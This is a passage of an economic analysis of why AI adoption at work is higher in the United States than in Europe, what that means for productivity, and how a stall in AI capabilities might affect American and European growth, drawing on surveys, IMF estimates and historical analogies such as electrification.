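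| Share of all working hours spent using it | 5.2% | About half the American share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands; less than a third in Germany, France and Italy |
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services, early 2025 | 7% | 4% |
| Firms using AI for any purpose, early 2025 | 34% (projected) | 20% |
| Working hours saved, across all workers | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The first three European averages don't cover the same countries: the worker surveys cover six countries, while the figures for firms cover the EU.

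The comparison of firms is less reliable than the comparison of workers. Bick and colleagues had to project the American figure of 34% from answers to a narrower question. After the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, only 17% of American firms said they used AI, less than the EU average. The researchers think the Census question misses some uses that the European survey records, partly because the European survey asks about eight specific technologies.

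AI companies' own data are mixed. Dupont and Pollack-Joyce find that the median EU country ranks 27th in the world for ChatGPT messages per person, ahead of the United States in 51st place. But in Anthropic data cited by Capital Economics, European use per person is about a third below America's. Europeans and Americans may prefer different products, which could explain some of this. Both measures also combine work and private use. In the survey, Americans are 18–68% more likely than workers in the six European countries to use AI at work, but only 11–41% more likely to use it outside work. That suggests European employers are a larger obstacle than workers' attitudes.

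### Why American workers use AI more

Bick and colleagues first calculated how much of the gap comes from differences in countries' workers and firms. They split it into two parts:

adoption gap = (difference in workforce × American adoption patterns) + (American workforce × difference in adoption patterns)

University graduates are about 25 percentage points more likely to use AI than other workers. If, for example, 45% of American workers had degrees and 30% of another country's did, education would explain about 3.8 points of the gap in AI use between the two countries.

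The gap averaged 10.9 points across both surveys, and differences in the workforce explained 6.1 of them. Occupation, industry and firm size mattered about twice as much as age, education and sex. They explained Sweden's whole gap but none of Britain's.

Encouragement from employers explained most of the rest. Among workers who received neither training nor AI tools, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged it and only 10% if it didn't. In America, 42% of workers received both encouragement and tools from their employers, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy. With encouragement included, the calculation explained more than 95% of the gap in five of the six countries and 67% in Britain.

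The researchers caution that this doesn't prove that encouragement causes people to use AI. A bank may encourage its analysts because their work suits AI well, or because many of them already use it. Still, European firms could test the effect cheaply by giving tools and encouragement to some teams before others.

### The effect on productivity so far

The time-saving figures imply that AI has raised American productivity by at most about 0.9% relative to Europe's. If workers used only half of the saved time to produce more, the effect would be less than 0.5%. Either way, AI use can explain less than a tenth of the divergence in output per hour since the end of 2019.

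Bick and colleagues get a larger figure from industry data. In the United States, industries where AI use was 10 percentage points higher had about 2.9 points more productivity growth from late 2022 to late 2025, relative to their earlier trends. Applying that ratio to the difference in AI use between the two economies implies an American gain of 3.2 points. Data from 29 European countries show a similar relationship between AI use and growth, which didn't exist from 2015 to 2019.

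But AI probably caused only part of that relationship. If each 10-point increase in AI use added 2.9 points to productivity, the 43% of Americans who use it would have raised output per hour by more than 12%, but total growth from 2023 to 2025 was less than 8%. Industries that use AI heavily may also have grown faster because demand for their products rose or because they were better managed. The researchers say they haven't established causality, and the lower estimate, based on time savings, is more plausible.

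### The IMF's estimate for Europe

Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend*, estimate for the International Monetary Fund that AI adoption will raise Europe's productivity by about 1.1% in total over five years, or roughly 0.2 percentage points a year. This is a one-time gain in the level of productivity.

The estimate depends on how many tasks AI can affect, how much firms can save on wages by adopting it, and how much more productive it makes people. Richer countries gain more because they have more office work and higher wages. Norway could gain up to 5% in the most optimistic scenario, while Romania would gain just under 2%.

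A faster fall in the cost of AI would raise the gains everywhere. Misch and colleagues also recommend several reforms:

- fewer barriers to selling services across EU borders, so that an AI company can reach more customers
- more integrated capital markets, to fund risky companies
- pensions and qualifications that workers can take to another country
- better-connected energy markets, to supply data centers
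- AI rules that governments can adjust as the technology changes

These reforms address the same weaknesses that Draghi and Aghion describe. Those weaknesses may explain why Capital Economics expects Europe's gains to be "smaller and slower" than America's.

The gap could widen further if AI speeds up research. Misch and colleagues think this could add one percentage point a year to American productivity growth in the long run, and somewhat less to Europe's. Aghion believes that by helping to produce new ideas, AI could add at least 0.2 points a year to growth, on top of the gains from automating ordinary tasks.

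### Do makers or users gain most?

One view is that AI will repeat the computer age and that the country that makes the technology will gain most. The United States has most of the leading AI companies and data centers, and American cloud companies dominate the European market. If a few companies came to control the best models, they could charge European customers more and keep most of the gains. Aghion worries about this because Google, Microsoft and Amazon grew so dominant after the IT revolution that they discouraged new competitors.

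The other view is that users everywhere will gain, because companies sell the same models worldwide and prices keep falling. In *Eurozone* (2025), Oxford Economics compares Europe's low AI investment to its record in the 1990s but expects European productivity to benefit this time. Bick and colleagues found that a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus tax in Europe, and that the basic version was free in both.

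At these prices, users keep most of the gain. AI users in the survey saved an average of 5.8% of their working hours, or 2.3 hours in a 40-hour week. If an hour of work costs an employer €30, that time is worth about €300 a month. Even if half of it is wasted, the rest is worth €150, more than seven times the subscription price. The AI maker's share of the gain could be much larger for AI agents, which use far more computing power.

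The evidence so far favors the second view for AI that people use at work, though the United States still gains more because its firms adopt AI faster. The history of computers is also less discouraging for Europe than the two-thirds figure suggests, because European buyers shared some of America's productivity gains through cheaper computers. Sweden has no leading AI developer, but 9% of its firms used AI to produce goods or services in early 2025, compared with 7% in the United States.

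## If models stopped improving, would American growth fall to Europe's rate?

A stall in AI capabilities alone probably wouldn't bring American productivity growth down to Europe's rate. AI's addition to growth would fade over several years as firms ran out of new uses for existing models. Growth would then return to roughly its rate without AI, which in the 2010s was still higher than Europe's. But the American lead was smaller than it appears in the usual figures, and much of it came from producing technology, a source of growth that could also fade.

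### Why growth could continue after a stall

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that most inventions raise productivity growth only while people are adopting them. If models stopped improving, AI would become more like those inventions, because there would be no better models to start new rounds of adoption.

The current round seems far from over, since most people who use AI at work still don't use it every day. Earlier workplace technologies, such as personal computers and the internet, took about a decade to reach 40–50% of workers and then spread more slowly (Arnon 2025, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*). Generative AI reached that range in little more than three years. After a stall, growth would therefore have to come more from people using AI for more of their work than from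 new users.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* that AI adoption at most firms consists mainly of subscriptions. These firms still have to decide which jobs to change, train their staff and connect AI to their own data. They could do much of this with the models they already have. Furman told Feng that people use only a small part of what existing models can do, so he would expect productivity gains even if the models never improved further.

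Anthropic estimated how large such gains could be by having Claude read 100,000 conversations and judge how long each task would have taken without AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average and that AI had cut the time by 80%. Anthropic then weighted the savings by how much time each occupation spends on such tasks and by its share of total wages. It estimated that if the whole economy adopted the models of the time over ten years, annual labor productivity growth would be 1.8 percentage points higher.

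Anthropic later cut this estimate by about half after counting how often Claude failed at its tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Even so, models now well behind the frontier could add about 0.9 points a year for a decade. That figure is probably still too optimistic, because it relies on Claude's own estimates of its usefulness and leaves out the time people spend checking its work.

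Arnon's estimate, for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, is much lower. He expects AI's contribution to productivity growth to peak at 0.2 percentage points a year in 2032. One reason is that he assumes firms will find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of the work AI could do. He also assumes AI saves 25% of labor costs on that work at first and 40% eventually. If a stall kept the saving at 25% and nothing else changed, the total gain by 2075 would be roughly 2.3% instead of 3.7%. That remaining gain would be too small to change American growth much.

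### Motors and tractors

American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s, but electricity didn't overtake steam until around 1920, according to Rinehart's *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026).

In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), David and Wright attribute the delay partly to the cost of replacing factories that still worked. Many owners installed electric motors in their old buildings, each turning a shaft that drove several machines. In the 1920s, they built new factories in which every machine had its own motor. These could have a single story, with machines arranged in the order of the work, and owners could change one section without shutting down the rest.

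| Period | Yearly growth in total factor productivity, American manufacturing |
|---|---|
| 1889–1909 | 0.7% |
| 1919–1929 | 5.3% |
| 1929–1937 | 2% |

Productivity growth rose in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause. This increase is good evidence that firms can get most of a technology's benefits decades after it becomes available.

But electricity kept improving during those decades. Power plants became much more efficient between 1910 and 1920, and the price of electricity fell. The end of mass immigration also made industrial workers more expensive, which gave firms another reason to reorganize. David and Wright warn against using electricity's timetable to predict that of computers, and the same caution applies to AI. Still, if AI capabilities stalled, existing models could also become cheaper to run as chips and software improved.

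The history of the tractor is less encouraging. American wheat farmers began using tractors in the 1920s, but most corn farmers didn't until about twenty years later. Rinehart cites Daniel Gross's finding that early tractors suited only a narrow range of jobs. Most farmers had no use for one until manufacturers developed more versatile machines.

AI probably resembles the electric motor in some jobs and the tractor in others. Existing models are already good enough for much customer support and routine programming, so firms mainly need to reorganize, as with the motor. Where a model still can't match a competent employee, firms may be waiting for a better one, as farmers did with the tractor, and they wouldn't get it if progress stalled.

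In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo think organization is the main obstacle in most of the economy. A tax authority, for example, could already use AI to find suspicious returns, but it must justify every decision legally and allow the taxpayer to appeal, so a better model would help only a little.

Their argument suggests that a stall would do limited damage, but also that adoption could disappoint for years. Reorganizing work can take a long time and still fail to make people more productive. They note that the United States spent $27 billion on digitizing hospital records from 2009, and that more than a decade later doctors spent roughly half their day filling them in.

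### How the computer boom ended

In a 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, the economist Chad Syverson writes that American output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s. He adds that past general purpose technologies have typically raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two.

The productivity slowdown that ended the computer boom began before the financial crisis of 2008, so the crisis did not start it. Fernald and Wang (2015), in *The Recent Rise and Fall of Rapid Productivity Growth*, trace the slowdown to industries that produced information technology or used it heavily. In the late 1990s, the producers accounted for over half of American growth in total factor productivity, although they made up only 5% of the economy. Competition had led chip companies to bring out new chips faster. In the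 early 2000s, the producers' contribution shrank, while that of heavy users, such as wholesalers and telecommunications companies, increased. The users' contribution fell sharply between 2004 and 2007.

Users therefore kept gaining for several years after the makers' gains peaked. If AI followed the same pattern, growth could stay high for a few years after models stopped improving, as firms made better use of the ones they had.

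The end of the computer boom is only a partial example of what happens when a technology stops improving. Progress in computer hardware slowed, but computers kept getting better, and smartphones and cloud computing were still to come. Fernald and Wang think the easiest gains had run out, since retailers and others had already reorganized around computers. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2017) also attributes the slowdown to some combination of slower technical progress and less movement of workers and capital to the most productive technology firms.

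So a productivity boom can end while the technology behind it is still improving, and fading gains from AI wouldn't prove that models had stalled. Growth also went back to about 1.5%, its rate before the boom, instead of falling further. The United States lost what computers had been adding to growth, but it kept the higher level of output.

### Three ten-year paths

The table applies the same logic to AI. All the paths are illustrations, not forecasts. The 2.5% rate is close to what Furman expects if AI succeeds. The euro area's rate is its 2010s average, taken from Bergeaud's *The Past, Present and Future of European Productivity*.

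| Path | Yearly growth in output per hour | Total gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| United States without AI gains | 1.5% | 16% |
| United States with AI gains throughout | 2.5% | 28% |
| United States with a stall | 2.5% for five years, then 1.5% | 22% |
| Euro area at its 2010s rate | 0.7% | 7% |

In year ten, output per hour on the stall path is about 5% below the path with AI gains throughout and 5% above the path without them. American growth in years six to ten is 1.5% a year, still more than twice the euro area's, because the stall removes the one point that AI was adding but leaves the 0.8-point lead that the United States had without it.

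An abrupt drop after five years is the least realistic part of this path. If AI's contribution instead shrank by 0.2 percentage points a year as firms finished reorganizing, the total gain would be about 24%.

### What would bring the two rates together

The 0.8-point gap overstates the American lead because the American rate covers only business outside farming, while the European rate covers the whole economy, including government, where measured productivity usually grows more slowly. Fernald and Wang calculated that productivity growth of 1.9% in American business would correspond to 1.6% in the whole economy. Subtracting the same 0.3 points from the American rate of 1.5% gives 1.2%, which reduces the lead to 0.5 points.

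The next table varies only the rate at which American productivity would grow without AI. In every row, AI adds one percentage point to annual growth for five years and nothing after that.

| American growth without AI | Lead over the euro area's 0.7% after the stall | Total American gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.8 points | 22% |
| 1.2% | 0.5 points | 18% |
| 1.0% | 0.3 points | 16% |
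| 0.7% | None | 13% |

American growth would match Europe's only if it fell to 0.7% without AI. The United States would have to lose both AI's contribution and whatever else made it grow faster than Europe.

American growth fell fairly close to Europe's rate after the computer boom. Bergeaud splits growth in output per hour into TFP growth and the contribution of additional capital. The figures below are the sum of the two.

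| Growth in output per hour, per year | United States | Euro area | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1995 | 1.2% | 2.4% | −1.2 points |
| 1995–2005 | 2.2% | 1.2% | 1.0 points |
| 2005–2022 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3 points |

Most of the American lead in growth disappeared when the boom ended, although the gap in the level of output per hour remained. The last period ends in 2022, so it leaves out the faster American growth since then. Even so, these figures are the best evidence against treating the American lead as permanent, because they show the euro area growing twice as fast before 1995.

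A stall could bring American growth close to Europe's rate if it spread to the rest of the technology industry. The studies that compare American and European industries attribute about two-thirds of the growth gap to the technology sector. Without that part, a lead of half a percentage point would shrink to less than 0.2 points. But an AI stall wouldn't by itself stop chip makers and software companies from improving their other products, so that whole part of the gap is unlikely to vanish.

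Wasted investment is a weaker reason to expect American growth to fall to Europe's rate. Suppose American companies spent $2 trillion on data centers that nobody needed, and the money would have earned 10% a year elsewhere. Output would be about $200 billion a year lower, or 0.6% of GDP. That is a large loss, but spread over ten years it would reduce growth by only 0.06 percentage points a year. A crash would also cut demand for a year or two, but the economy could later recover.

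A long period of cautious investment would do more harm. If capital per hour grew only half as fast as in 2025, productivity growth would fall by almost half a percentage point, which would eliminate most of America's like-for-like lead over Europe for as long as the caution lasted. But some of that fall would only reverse the AI investment boom, rather than reduce the growth America had without AI.

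Firms could also damage themselves by preparing for better models that never arrived. Frey warns in Social Europe that companies hiring fewer junior lawyers and analysts because of AI will eventually lack experts to check its work. After a stall, those companies would have to rebuild that expertise.

American growth may also hold up better than the stall path suggests. Syverson points out that the recent pickup in productivity began at about the same time as a rise in new businesses and in people changing jobs. If those changes caused part of the pickup, that part could outlast a stall.

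Syverson also found that industries that use more AI tended to speed up more, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance, mainly because retail sped up a great deal while using little AI. Without retail, the relationship was more than twice as strong. This is too little evidence to show how much of the current growth depends on AI.

Finally, AI could raise growth by helping people invent other things. Baily and colleagues compare it to other inventions that make research more efficient. A microscope that never improves can still lead to new discoveries for decades. Existing AI models could do the same, although scientists might use up the easiest discoveries first.

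### What a stall would do for Europe

A stall would help followers catch up with the leading AI developers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that customers can switch models almost instantly, so a developer has little protection once its model is no longer better than its rivals'. In May 2026, a million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25, compared with $1.15 from MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese open-weight model. Few customers would pay about 22 times as much if the cheaper model were just as good.

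The leading developers' profits would probably fall, but perhaps not as much as their prices. They now spend heavily on training new models to stay ahead, and they could stop if more training no longer produced better models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo worry, however, that innovators tend to keep spending too long. The British company EMI invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s but put its revenue into staying ahead of competitors, and by 1980 it needed a rescue.

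Lower prices would benefit users everywhere, including in the United States. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of roughly $118 billion. If their prices halved and customers used the same amount of AI, the two companies would lose $59 billion a year in revenue, or about 0.2% of American GDP. Much of that money would stay with American customers, so Europe would gain even less. A price war among AI developers therefore couldn't bring American productivity growth down to Europe's rate.

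A stall could still cause an investment downturn. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warns that stronger competition could reduce the profit margins investors expect from AI, leading to less investment and a sudden fall in financial markets, even if AI made firms more productive. Users would gain while investors in AI developers lost money, and the United States has far more of those investors than Europe.

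Some analysts think Europe should plan on using AI developed elsewhere. In *The smart second mover*, Saa-Requejo compares Europe to nineteenth-century Germany and the United States, which adopted technologies that Britain had developed first. He thinks European carmakers, drug companies and machine makers could gain more by applying AI than by trying to build the best models. CSDS (2025), a research center in Brussels, expects computing to become cheaper and more models to become available as AI matures, which would reduce the need for Europe to build everything itself.

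The opposing argument is that the best models will keep pulling ahead. Grimm argues in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* that small differences in ability can decide who wins a lawsuit or a financial trade, so customers may pay a great deal for a slightly better model. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, reported revenue less than 1% of Anthropic's. Meta planned to spend $125 billion on chips in 2026, more than Germany spends on defense, and was still failing to catch up. But this argument depends on continued progress, and Grimm accepts that other developers, including European ones, could catch up if it slowed.

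How quickly other companies caught up with the leaders would depend on what caused the stall. If known methods had reached their limits, other companies could copy them and soon have equally good models. If the stall came from a shortage of chips, the companies that already had the most chips might keep their lead. Europe hosts 5–6% of the world's AI computing power, compared with roughly 75% in the United States, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems*. A chip shortage would also limit how much AI Europeans could use, even if the models were free.

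Politics could keep Europe from taking the cheapest route, which is to adopt open models. The Centre for Future Generations argues that adopting Chinese open-weight models would only replace one foreign dependency with another. Frederike's *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* criticizes a scenario in which Washington and Beijing both ban open models and leave Europe dependent on American ones. A stall would weaken the case for such bans insofar as they were meant to protect a technological lead, because there would be less of a lead to protect.

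Equally good models wouldn't guarantee equally large productivity gains. Britain was behind the United States in supplying cheap electricity to factories, but after the First World War its factories switched to electric power faster, and they had caught up by the end of the 1930s. David and Wright attribute this to British firms' ability to copy methods that Americans had already worked out. Yet British manufacturing TFP grew by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, compared with 5.3% in American manufacturing in the 1920s. Britain had lost export markets and had an overvalued currency, but David and Wright also think American firms had better-suited workers and more experience in reorganizing production.

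Europe faces a similar problem with AI, because its employers give workers less encouragement to use it and fewer tools than American employers do. A stall would give European employers more time to catch up, but they would still have to change how they work.

American and European growth rates could also become equal because Europe sped up, without American growth falling to Europe's old rate. Suppose AI eventually adds as much to European productivity as to American productivity, but Europe takes ten years to get the benefit instead of five. AI would then add half a percentage point a year to Europe's growth, raising it from 0.7% to 1.2%. After a stall in year five, the whole American economy would also be growing by 1.2% a year, on the like-for-like estimate. Over the ten years, output per hour would have risen by 18% in the United States and 13% in Europe, so the gap between them would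 be wider than at the start. Once European firms had finished adopting AI, Europe's growth would fall back to 0.7% unless something else had improved.
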